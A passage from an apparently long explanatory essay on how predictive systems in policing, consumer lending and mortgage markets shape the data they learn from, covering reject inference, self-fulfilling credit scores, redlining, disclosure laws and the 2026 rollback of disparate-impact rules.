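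The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Chicago's police always said that the score was one of several sources of information and that experts made the decisions, and a European force could say the same. The Chicago model also predicted who would be shot, which the ban doesn't mention. Pasco County's point score might fall outside the ban for a different reason, since the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Forecasts for places, such as PredPol's, are generally not banned because they don't assess individuals. Where the ban applies, a developer has to abandon the system and can't comply by finding a better measure of crime.

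Federal agencies in the United States have extended prediction to drivers, according to reporting summarized in an opinion article, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026). In 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the Border Patrol was using AI to scan its license plate reader records and mark cars as suspicious based on their driving patterns. Officers then pull those cars over. The American Civil Liberties Union has since listed such stops by the Border Patrol and police in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. It also described a woman whom an officer stopped during a road trip through several states in September 2025 because her route had been flagged. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that teams in the Department of Homeland Security, the Border Patrol's parent department, were also choosing people to stop based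 on their financial activity.

These stops have a severe selective-labels problem because officers learn what is in the cars they search but nothing about the ones they let pass. Even a long record of seizures would therefore not show that the flags work better than chance. A fair test would need some randomly chosen stops for comparison, which would raise its own legal problems. It is not publicly known whether the results of stops go back into the system.

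Reviewers may not be able to count the wrong flags from the records. Laperruque writes that officers concealed the real reason for several of these stops, and that it came out only through drivers' inquiries or in court. If the paperwork gives a traffic violation as the reason, a reviewer can't tell which stops began with a flag.

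## How credit scores shape the defaults they predict

Lenders have the same selective-labels problem with the people they refuse as officers have with the cars they let pass. They often base refusals on credit scores. Blattner and Nelson (2021) explain in *How Costly is Noise?* that standard American scores are meant to predict whether a borrower will default within two years, where default means paying less than the minimum due for three months in a row.

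Lending can distort its own data in two ways. When a lender refuses an applicant, it doesn't see whether that person would have repaid. A low score can also help cause a default by making credit more expensive or harder to get. More data would help with the first problem, but more data on defaults that the score helped cause would only make the score look more accurate.

### What a refusal hides

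In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub refused 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans whose outcomes are known, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). About 16% of the loans (8,644) ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applications, which made up 86% of the total, would have led to defaults. From these records alone, the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires outside information.

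A lender can see a wrong approval as a loss in its accounts, but nothing in its records reveals a wrong refusal, which costs the lender some interest and denies the applicant a loan. A lender that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become too strict. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds this in a mathematical model, where a lender that approves only people above its current cutoff can end up setting the cutoff too high.

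### Persistent denial

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) models a lender of this kind that keeps retraining. In each period, the lender fits a model to all the outcomes it has seen, approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above a cutoff, and adds the outcomes of those loans to its data. The system "censors" applicants with a given set of features if every later model also puts them below the cutoff. The lender then never sees an outcome for anyone with those features, so retraining adds no evidence about them.

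A lender that persistently denies loans to a group may be right that the group is unlikely to repay, but its data would look the same if the lender were wrong.

The researchers simulated three ways persistent denial can begin and measured how well each system ranked applicants using the AUC. This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen non-defaulter as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

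| What started the denial | AUC on the lender's own data | True AUC | Own-data AUC without the fault | True AUC without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first data set had nobody from the group who repaid | 0.811 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| The lender tightened its cutoff once, in the first period | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| The first data set had a shifted feature for the group | 0.787 | 0.614 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

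In all three cases the faulty system had the higher AUC on its own data, so a lender choosing on that basis would have picked the worse system. The second row is probably the most realistic, because lenders tighten their standards in a recession. In the simulation, a single tightening permanently excluded a group.

Bad records can have the same effect. Suppose 70 of 100 similar applicants would repay, but the records miss 40% of their repayments. Only 42 then appear to have repaid, and a lender that wants better than even odds will refuse all 100. Retraining alone did not end the refusals in any of the simulations. But the researchers built the fault into every simulation, so the results can't show how many real lenders have it.

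### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have known for decades that they lack repayment outcomes for the applicants they refuse, and many fill them in with guesses. This practice is called reject inference, and *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviews it. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another applies the model built on approved customers to refused applicants and treats its predictions as real outcomes. In a third, called parceling, the lender sorts refused applicants into score bands and can assume a somewhat higher default rate in each band than it saw among approved customers with similar scores.

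All of these methods use what the lender already believes about refused applicants, so they can't show that the belief is wrong. Gayler (2017) argues in *A case study of reject inference* that such methods shouldn't work in principle because they add no information, though people in the industry generally think they work well enough. Gayler's data set also included outcomes from outside the lender, and it showed that extrapolating from approved customers could be very misleading.

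Reweighting doesn't solve this problem either. The filter for patrol data works because officers visit every area some of the time, but a lender that always refuses a certain kind of applicant has no repayment records from those applicants to reweight.

More sophisticated statistics may not help. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Its author helped publish a correction for the missing outcomes in 2013, but now concludes that the data can't identify what that correction was meant to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain their models with reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall (the share of relevant cases a model finds) collapses.

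A lender can get real information by checking whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. Chen and Astebro (2017) warn of problems with the legality, quality and cost of such data. The data also cover only people who got a loan somewhere. If lenders use similar scores, the same people may be refused everywhere, or get credit only at a high price. Market Business News' *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* describes an October 2026 theory paper by Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat in which overlapping errors shift lending to high-rate lenders, even though each lender's accuracy stays the same. Defaults on these loans are harder to interpret, because a default on an expensive loan is weak evidence that the person would have defaulted on a cheap one.

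### Lending to people at random

The most direct way to test whether refusals are right is to approve some applicants regardless of their scores, but few lenders have published the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo at the time. In the random sample, 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of those that Monedo approved in the normal way.

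Most of Monedo's refusals were therefore right. The company usually approved 20% to 40% of applications. For the overall rate to be 66%, between about 73% and 84% of the people it refused must have been bad risks. The other 16% to 27%, roughly, would have repaid, and nobody could have estimated this share without the random sample.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random sample to test methods of guessing whether refused applicants would have defaulted. A model that ignored these applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the sample. Counting them all as defaulters reduced the AUC to 0.668, and parceling raised it only to 0.804. The team's own method reached 0.817. It adds guessed outcomes only for refused applicants who are neither too similar to the approved ones nor too different from them, and only where its predictions are confident.

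They got a bigger improvement from changing how they tested the model. Testing it only on approved customers gave an AUC that was typically off by 0.12. They then added the refused applicants, drew a random outcome for each based on the default risk from an earlier score, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the typical error to 0.01. If the average loan is $375 and half the money is lost in a default, the better test is worth about $29 a loan and the better training method about $3. A lender therefore has a financial reason to find out how good its score is. But the method takes refused applicants' risk from the earlier score, so if that score was wrong about a group, the test will repeat the mistake.

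Random lending is expensive. At the rates above, Monedo's sample produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have. Defaults also damage borrowers' credit records, and borrowers may take the offer of a loan as a sign that they can afford it. A lender may have trouble explaining to a refused applicant why somebody with an identical record got a loan.

The random sample can also be too small to help people who are wrongly refused. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses a group that makes up 1% of its refusals, and it approves 1% of refused applicants at random. Only one in 10,000 refused applicants will then be a member of the group who gets a loan. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* gives an example in which the lender waits 100 periods for one such case, which implies about 100 refusals a period. The paper calls two-year periods normal in lending,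 so the wait would be 200 years. A lender with LendingClub's volume would get about 34 cases from one year's applications, but only by making almost 3,400 random loans.

A lender has cheaper options. It can limit its test loans to refused applicants above a minimum score, as *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proposes, but it then learns nothing about anyone below that score. It can also tell refused applicants what they would have to change to be approved. In simulations where the features actually affected repayment, this advice raised the wrongly refused group's approval rate from zero to 42%, and to 53% when combined with random approvals. The rate would have been 59% without the original fault. The advice works less well if people can change a feature without becoming more likely to repay, and it doesn't help anyone who can't make the change.

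### Thin credit files

People with little borrowing history have what lenders call thin files, and some have no usable file at all. *Algorithmic Censoring* reports that about 26 million Americans are shut out of credit because they can't show that they are creditworthy. Without a borrowing record, they can't get the loan they need to build one.

Blattner and Nelson used the credit reports of 50 million people to measure how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups. Refused mortgage applicants have no mortgage to repay or default on, so the researchers checked whether these applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

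A noisy credit score is worse at telling good risks from bad ones, even if it isn't too low on average. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that one missed payment from years ago has little effect on a long record but can dominate the record of someone with a single credit card. Some people who would have repaid then look just like people who wouldn't have.

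Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy by training a separate model for each group and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight, but the gap hardly changed, even with advanced machine learning. Differences in credit files, such as the number of loans and the length of the history, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no defaults on file, and default seems to be inherently harder to predict for some groups.

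Blattner and Nelson also estimated how the noise in credit scores affects lending. Banks lend more in certain neighborhoods just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, so some applicants who would normally just miss out get loans. If ten extra loans produce three extra defaults, the default rate among these borderline applicants is 30%. This works somewhat like a random lending test. They used these rates in a model of mortgage lending and found that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would be loans that were inefficient to refuse.

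Unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit files later, a pattern Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". Economists use "hysteresis" for effects that outlast their cause. If Blattner and Nelson are right, a scoring company can't fix the problem by revising its formula, because somebody first has to lend to people who have had less access to credit or find another record of how they pay.

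Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. Their machine learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better, and it improved these groups' standing. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, since a better model can help people with poor data even if it leaves much of the gap between them and everyone else.

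### When a low score helps cause a default

Even if a lender saw every outcome, its score might have changed some of them. People with low scores default more often, but they also tend to have less money, so simply comparing them with people who have high scores can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of their finances. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found a rule that changes a person's score and nothing else.

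When someone applies for credit, the lender's request to see their file is recorded on their credit report as an inquiry, and several inquiries can lower their score. To avoid penalizing people for comparing offers, one scoring rule counts all inquiries within 14 days as one. Someone whose inquiries fall just inside the 14 days is scored as having one inquiry, and someone who takes slightly longer is scored as having two, even though their credit reports list the same inquiries. Comparing these two groups is fair as long as they are otherwise alike, which seems reasonable unless many borrowers know the rule and plan around it.

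An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among people who already had negative marks, it raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling. For example, if default rates in two score bands differed by 20 percentage points, the scores themselves would cause at least 2.6 of those points.

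An increase of 3.2 percentage points in the default rate is surprisingly large for a five-point drop in score. If every five points had the same effect, a score 100 points lower would add 64 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the effect comes mostly from people near a lender's cutoff, for whom five points determine whether they get a loan or what it costs. People with clean records may have other ways to borrow. The 13% is a minimum, so it is probably safer to rely on than any figure scaled up from the 3.2 points.

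Other evidence suggests that scores affect default. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave borrowers with similar risk different scores, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. On an online lending marketplace, a score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76%, which would turn a 10% default rate into 2.4%. The pandemic was just beginning, so the effect may differ in normal times.

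But removing debts from a credit report doesn't always help the borrower. In 2023, the credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts under $500. Duarte, Fonseca and two colleagues found that this had little or no effect on people's access to credit or on default (Gies College of Business, 2025). Their finding is consistent with a self-fulfilling score, since a change that doesn't make credit easier to get has no obvious way to prevent defaults.

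### How a score can gain from the damage it does

Duarte and Fonseca also asked whether a scoring company would want to prevent these defaults. They show that it would if its goal were accurate forecasts, but not if its goal were to separate defaulters from non-defaulters, because the defaults a score causes would then count in its favor.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 borrowers have a high credit score and 1,000 have a low one. If the scores had no effect, 5% of the first group and 15% of the second would default. Now suppose the low score makes credit more expensive, which raises the second group's default rate to 18%.

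| | Score has no effect | Low score causes defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High score: repay / default | 950 / 50 | 950 / 50 |
| Low score: repay / default | 850 / 150 | 820 / 180 |
| Total: repay / default | 1,800 / 200 | 1,770 / 230 |

To calculate the AUC, pair every borrower who repaid with every borrower who defaulted. A pair counts as 1 if the one who repaid has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. If the scores have no effect,

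AUC = [950 × 150 + ½(950 × 50 + 850 × 150)] / (1,800 × 200) = 230,000 / 360,000 = 0.639.

If the low score causes defaults,

AUC = [950 × 180 + ½(950 × 50 + 820 × 180)] / (1,770 × 230) = 268,550 / 407,100 = 0.660.

The score caused 30 people to default, and its AUC went up.

Forecast accuracy moves the other way. Give each borrower a predicted default probability p, and let the outcome be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the person defaults and p² if not. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that a share p of the people with forecast p really do default, the average squared error is

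p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaged over the two groups, this gives

- without the effect: ½(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.0875
- with the effect: ½(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.82) = 0.0976

In the second line, the company has retrained its model and now correctly predicts 18%. Its forecasts are still worse on average, because an outcome with an 18% chance is harder to predict than one with a 15% chance.

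The AUC doesn't always reward this damage, and squared error doesn't always penalize it. If the damage fell on high scorers instead and raised their default rate from 5% to 8%, the AUC would drop to 0.586. But Duarte and Fonseca found the damage among people with black marks, who tend to have the low scores at which the AUC rewards it. Once more than half of a group defaults, further defaults improve the squared error, because p(1 − p) then falls as p rises. In a group as risky as Monedo's random sample, raising the default rate from 66% to 70% would lower the squared error from 0.224 to 0.210.

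A company that tries several versions of a score, using each for a while, and keeps the one with the highest AUC will favor versions whose low scores do more harm, even if nobody intends this. Testing a new score on old data probably favors the old score over a replacement that would have been better for the same people, because the old score was in use when those defaults happened and caused some of them.

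### Loans that change what borrowers own

A loan can also leave a borrower better off. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, July 2026) describes a lending simulator in which people who repay a loan gain wealth, while those who default or get no loan neither gain nor lose any. In the simulator, groups that are often refused apply less. An AI system learned by trial and error whom to approve. Its aim was to make a profit while keeping men and women equal by some measure.

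The choice of measure made a large difference. When the system had to approve creditworthy people in both groups at equal rates, it met the target early. The target then no longer constrained it, and it behaved like a system that maximized only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the system instead had to keep the two groups' average wealth equal, the wealth gap closed and nearly everyone got a loan, while the lender earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

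A real lender would have trouble checking the approval target because it depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, whereas a survey could measure everyone's wealth. But the simulator makes generous lending look safer than it is, because in it loans don't change anyone's risk of default and defaults don't harm borrowers. Two-thirds of the loans in Monedo's random sample went bad, and many of those borrowers might have been better off with a refusal.

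## Redlining and the data lenders were forced to publish

Refusing loans can also damage the property that would secure them, and American mortgage lending has the longest record of this kind of loop. In 1934 the federal government set up the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against borrowers who stop paying. To get this insurance, a loan had to meet the FHA's underwriting rules, which helped determine where people could borrow. By 1949 the FHA insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021, *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*).

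The FHA's 1934 manual listed the arrival of "undesirable racial or nationality groups" as one of the more important threats to a neighborhood. Even the possibility of their arrival during the life of a mortgage could lower a property's rating or disqualify it. The FHA was using the race of the neighbors as a proxy for how well a house would hold its value. Refusing loans because of a house's location and who lives nearby became known as redlining, after the red areas on federal maps.

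A lender can sell the house if the borrower stops paying, so it cares about the resale price. But that price depends on whether the next buyer can get a mortgage. Suppose a house is worth $5,000 and carries a $4,000 loan. The FHA then refuses to insure mortgages in the neighborhood, most buyers have to pay cash or borrow on worse terms, and the price falls to $3,500. A lender that has to sell the house loses $500, and the next appraiser who looks at recent sales finds that the neighborhood really is a bad risk. Owners can't borrow for repairs either, so the houses deteriorate.

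This loop is harder to detect than the one in policing. Extra patrols can distort crime records while crime stays the same, and a good survey of victims would reveal the distortion. Refusing mortgages lowers actual house prices, so even perfect records would seem to confirm the forecast. To see the error, somebody has to compare redlined neighborhoods with similar ones that kept their access to credit.

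### How much the ratings caused

The red areas come from maps by another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which had refinanced about a tenth of the country's nonfarm mortgages by 1936 to limit foreclosures. Between 1935 and 1940 it mapped 239 cities with the help of local brokers and appraisers, grading neighborhoods from A (green) to D (red). Race could decide the grade. According to the form for one D area in Tacoma, Washington, the area might have been yellow, the color for C, without its Black and foreign families. In 1935 the magazine of the board that directed HOLC predicted that the agency's appraisals would "affect all property values for many years".

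In 1930, Black people made up 14.6% of residents in D areas and 1.5% in C areas, so the maps partly recorded differences that already existed. To isolate the effect of the maps, Aaronson and colleagues studied 149 cities and compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of each boundary. Even within these strips, the gap between C and D areas in the Black share of residents had grown from 2.6 percentage points in 1910 to 6.2 in 1930, before the maps existed.

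The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they built a set of comparison boundaries, weighted so that race and housing had changed in almost the same way there as at the real ones before the maps were drawn. Second, they looked only at boundaries that the mapmakers had little reason to put where they did, such as lines that merely closed off an area. Before the maps, the two sides of those lines had no differences or diverging trends.

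The researchers estimate that the maps could account for 15% to 30% of the gaps between C and D neighborhoods in Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and for 40% of the gap in house values. Most of each gap therefore had other causes. Along the boundaries between B and C neighborhoods, where almost no Black people lived before the maps were drawn, the maps explained about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values. The researchers could not say why the effect was larger there, but it suggests that a lower grade could harm a neighborhood regardless of who lived there at the time.

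HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, which allowed another test that did not depend on boundaries. It compared cities just above that size with cities just below it. Home ownership, house values and rents fell in the mapped cities relative to the others. The same comparison at an arbitrary cutoff of 25,000 showed no such difference.

Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, blame the FHA instead. From its beginning, the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income neighborhoods where most urban Black Americans lived. It judged neighborhoods with block-level data from the census and relief programs, and the pattern hardly changed after HOLC drew its maps. HOLC lent widely in those neighborhoods and to Black homeowners, and it finished making its loans before it completed the maps. Fishback and colleagues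 conclude that the maps had little effect on where either program did business.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fishback and colleagues studied where two federal programs operated in the 1930s, while Aaronson and colleagues studied what happened to neighborhoods over the following decades. The second study measures the combined effect of both agencies where the FHA's boundaries coincided with HOLC's. In Chicago, one of the few cities with an available FHA map, 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps.

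But the FHA alone can't easily explain the differences between cities, because it operated on both sides of the 40,000 cutoff. HOLC's methods may have influenced private lenders, though historians disagree about how many lenders saw its maps. One historian found that officials allowed only 50 or 60 copies of each map. Another argues that regulators told lenders to draw similar maps of their own. There is good evidence that redlining did lasting harm, but weaker evidence about how much of that harm came from HOLC's maps.

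### From a ban to compulsory measurement

The FHA printed its racial rule in a manual, and the housing lawyer Charles Abrams attacked the policy in his 1955 book *Forbidden Neighbors*. Congress did not ban racial discrimination in home lending until 1968, so the delay had little to do with people not knowing about the rule. The people it harmed had little power over the agency, and the lenders it protected had no reason to complain.

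The ban also left part of the loop in place. A lender could stop considering race and still refuse to lend in a neighborhood because its house prices were low, even though earlier refusals had helped lower them. To show this, residents needed to know where lenders were making loans. In the early 1970s neighborhood groups, including one led by Gale Cincotta in Chicago, gathered evidence that local savings institutions took deposits from their areas but made few loans there, and they lobbied Congress to make lenders disclose where they lent.

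| Year | Law | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Fair Housing Act | No racial discrimination in housing, including home loans |
| 1974 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | No discrimination by sex or marital status in any kind of credit; Congress later added race and other grounds |
| 1975 | Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) | Lenders must disclose where they make home loans |
| 1977 | Community Reinvestment Act | Regulators must rate how well banks serve their local areas, including poorer ones, and consider that record when banks apply for certain approvals |

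HMDA required lenders to disclose data that they had no commercial reason to publish and that others could use against them, but it did not require them to change any lending decisions. At first, lenders reported only the loans they made in each area, so a bank with few loans in a Black neighborhood could answer that few people there had applied.

In 1988 the reporter Bill Dedman used these data for "The Color of Money", a series in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. He found that local banks and savings institutions made about five times as many home loans in White neighborhoods as in Black neighborhoods with similar incomes. The next year Congress expanded HMDA to make lenders report individual applications, including refusals and the applicant's race, sex and income. The public could now see which applications lenders refused, but not whether those applicants would have repaid.

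### The Boston Federal Reserve study

The first expanded data, for 1990, showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as White applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories and debts, and they were right that nobody could tell discrimination from ordinary caution without them.

As a bank regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston was well placed to ask lenders for the missing information. Alicia Munnell and three colleagues there sought records on all the roughly 1,200 applications that Black and Hispanic people made in the Boston area in 1990, and on a random sample of about 3,300 from White applicants. They asked lenders for 38 additional items on each application, such as the applicant's credit history, debts compared with income, and loan size compared with the property's value. They ended up with about 3,000 usable applications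 and published *Mortgage Lending in Boston* in 1992 and a journal version in 1996.

Lenders had refused 28% of the minority applicants and 10% of the White applicants. The researchers then used a regression to estimate the effect of race while holding the other items constant, and the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about eight. The lenders' objection therefore explained more than half of the gap, but minority applicants were still much more likely to be refused than White applicants who looked the same on paper.

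The study drew heavy criticism, much of it about errors in the data. The economists Theodore Day and Stan Liebowitz pointed to records that seemed impossible or inconsistent, and David Horne of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, found mistakes when he rechecked loan files. Munnell's colleagues replied that the gap remained when they removed suspicious records. Stephen Ross and John Yinger reanalyzed the data in their 2002 book *The Color of Credit* and also concluded that errors could not explain the result. They left open whether minority applicants had applied more often to lenders with stricter standards.

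Critics and defenders of the study also disagreed about which variables to hold constant. The gap became much smaller when critics controlled for the lender's own statement of whether an applicant's credit history met its guidelines. Defenders answered that lenders made this statement after deciding on the application, so it could have been a justification for a refusal. If so, controlling for it would hide the discrimination the study was trying to measure.

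The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at defaults instead. He argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers they approved should default less often, and the available evidence did not show this. But average default rates can fail to reveal a stricter standard. Suppose a lender accepts White applicants with up to a 12% chance of default and Black applicants with up to 8%. Of 100 approved White borrowers, 90 have a 1% chance of default and 10 have a 12% chance, so 2.1% default. Of 100 approved Black borrowers, 50 have a 1% chance and 50 have an 8% chance, so 4.5% default. The Black borrowers default more often despite the stricter standard because more of them are close to the cutoff.

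The critics showed that the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the study still revealed more than any outsider could have found in the public data. The regulator ran the study only after lenders were forced to disclose their data, which made the raw gap impossible to ignore.

### The law in December 2026

A regulator can use discrimination law against a faulty proxy either by proving that a lender meant to discriminate or by relying on disparate-impact liability. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender is responsible for unequal effects, even without proof of intent, unless it can justify the practice. This matters more for feedback loops, because a loop can harm a group without anyone intending it. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included this "effects test" since 1977.

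That test is no longer in the regulation. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to stop using disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, then closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on it, according to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2024*. The CFPB's *2025 Enforcement Lookback* adds that the agency ended consent orders (settlements that a court or agency can enforce) in cases based on redlining or similar theories.

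On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the CFPB expected lower costs for lenders but had no data to quantify them. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers might face greater barriers to credit.

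The legal case for the change rests on statutory wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law covers practices that "otherwise make unavailable" housing. ECOA only forbids creditors to "discriminate against" an applicant. The Federal Trade Commission, which has also dropped such claims, relies on this difference, according to National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories*. The argument about what Congress wrote is serious, but it has no bearing on whether unequal effects are a useful warning that a proxy has gone wrong.

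Fair-lending groups sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). State laws also remain in force, and fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

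The same federal rule stops lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which lend to groups that have had trouble getting credit. That removes one way to add to the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied.

Mortgage disclosure requirements so far remain in force. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* (2026) announced loan-level data from about 4,768 lenders. Lenders must file their 2027 data by March 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Filing Instructions Guide for 2027 HMDA Data Submission is Released* (2026). For 2026, banks and similar institutions with assets of $59 million or less are exempt. A March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, told the CFPB to consider raising that limit for smaller banks, defined as those with less than $100 billion in assets. The order gives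 no new limit, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Seeks to Promote Mortgage Lending by Community and Smaller Banks* points out that the limit is set by statute, so lenders' critics could challenge a change made by regulation.

In May 2026 the CFPB dropped loan prices and the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders will have to report for a newer database of small-business loans. The agency argued that a new system should start small and grow, as mortgage disclosure had. Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB’s Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, replies that computers were far less powerful in 1975, and that regulators took more than 25 years to add prices to the mortgage data.

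### How long measurement and change took

The FHA's racial rule dates from its 1934 manual. Congress banned discrimination in home lending in 1968 and required lenders to disclose where they lent in 1975. The data did not cover individual applicants until 1990, and the Boston study appeared in 1992, 58 years after the manual.

Change came faster once the data were detailed enough to support accusations against particular lenders. The Justice Department investigated Decatur Federal, an Atlanta savings institution, after the 1988 newspaper series, and reached a settlement with it in 1992. The data made the ban enforceable against lenders that no longer put racial rules in writing. They can't explain why the FHA stopped using race explicitly, because the ban came before any data were public.

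The neighborhoods recovered slowly after the law changed. Aaronson and colleagues find that many of the maps' effects faded after 1970, and they think the new laws may have helped. By 2010 the gap in the Black share of residents across the boundaries between C and D areas had fallen to 3 percentage points, from about 15 in 1950. But the gap in home ownership across the boundaries between B and C areas was 6.3 points in 2010, wider than the 4.7 points in 1930, before HOLC drew its maps.

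## What forced changes to credit scoring: losses, regulators and outside monitors

Redlining began as federal policy, and ending it took an act of Congress. Companies that sell credit scores can revise their formulas whenever they like, and they should have a good reason to when an error costs lenders money. But lenders see which borrowers default, not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If financial losses drive corrections, errors that lead to defaults should therefore disappear sooner than errors that lead to wrong refusals.

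### Default models in the subprime boom

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. After 2000, American lenders sold a fast-growing share of these loans through securitization, in which investors buy claims on large pools of loans. To value a pool, investors and rating agencies relied on statistical models that predicted how many of its loans would default.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) explains why those models broke down. Hard information about an applicant, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the house's value, fits in a data file. Soft information, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or whether the appraiser inflated the house's value, comes from interviewing the applicant or studying the file, which takes a loan officer's time. A lender that keeps the loan will spend that time on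 borderline applicants because it bears the loss if they default. If the lender sells the loan instead, the price depends only on what investors can verify, so it doesn't recover the cost of the interview.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. Interviews weed out 15 of those 20, so the lender makes 85 loans and five default, a rate of about 6%. A model fitted to these loans will estimate that risk for anyone with that score. The lender then starts selling its loans, drops the interviews and lends to all 100, and 20% default. The applicants and their scores are the same, but the 6% rate depended on the interviews, which aren't recorded in the model's data.

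This is an example of Goodhart's law. Once investors set prices by credit scores and loan sizes, lenders had an incentive to make any loan that looked good on those measures, even if they had other reasons to doubt it.

The January 2009 draft of the same paper, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, reports estimates from subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders must have been setting rates mostly on other grounds. By 2006, the two measures explained almost 50%.

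The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was low, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. The model predicted that about 6.1% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. From 2003 on, they were also much larger for loans with little documentation of income and assets, where an interview would have been most useful. As a check, the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, and the average error was close to zero.

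Retraining helped, but not enough.

| Loans issued in | Defaults missed by the model fitted to 1997–2000 | Defaults missed by a model refitted up to the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 percentage points | 8.3 percentage points |
| 2006 | 25.5 percentage points | 15.1 percentage points |

Even the right-hand column makes retraining look better than it would have been in practice. It uses two-year outcomes for loans issued up to the year before, but a real lender in 2005 could not have known how a loan from 2004 would turn out and would have had to use older data.

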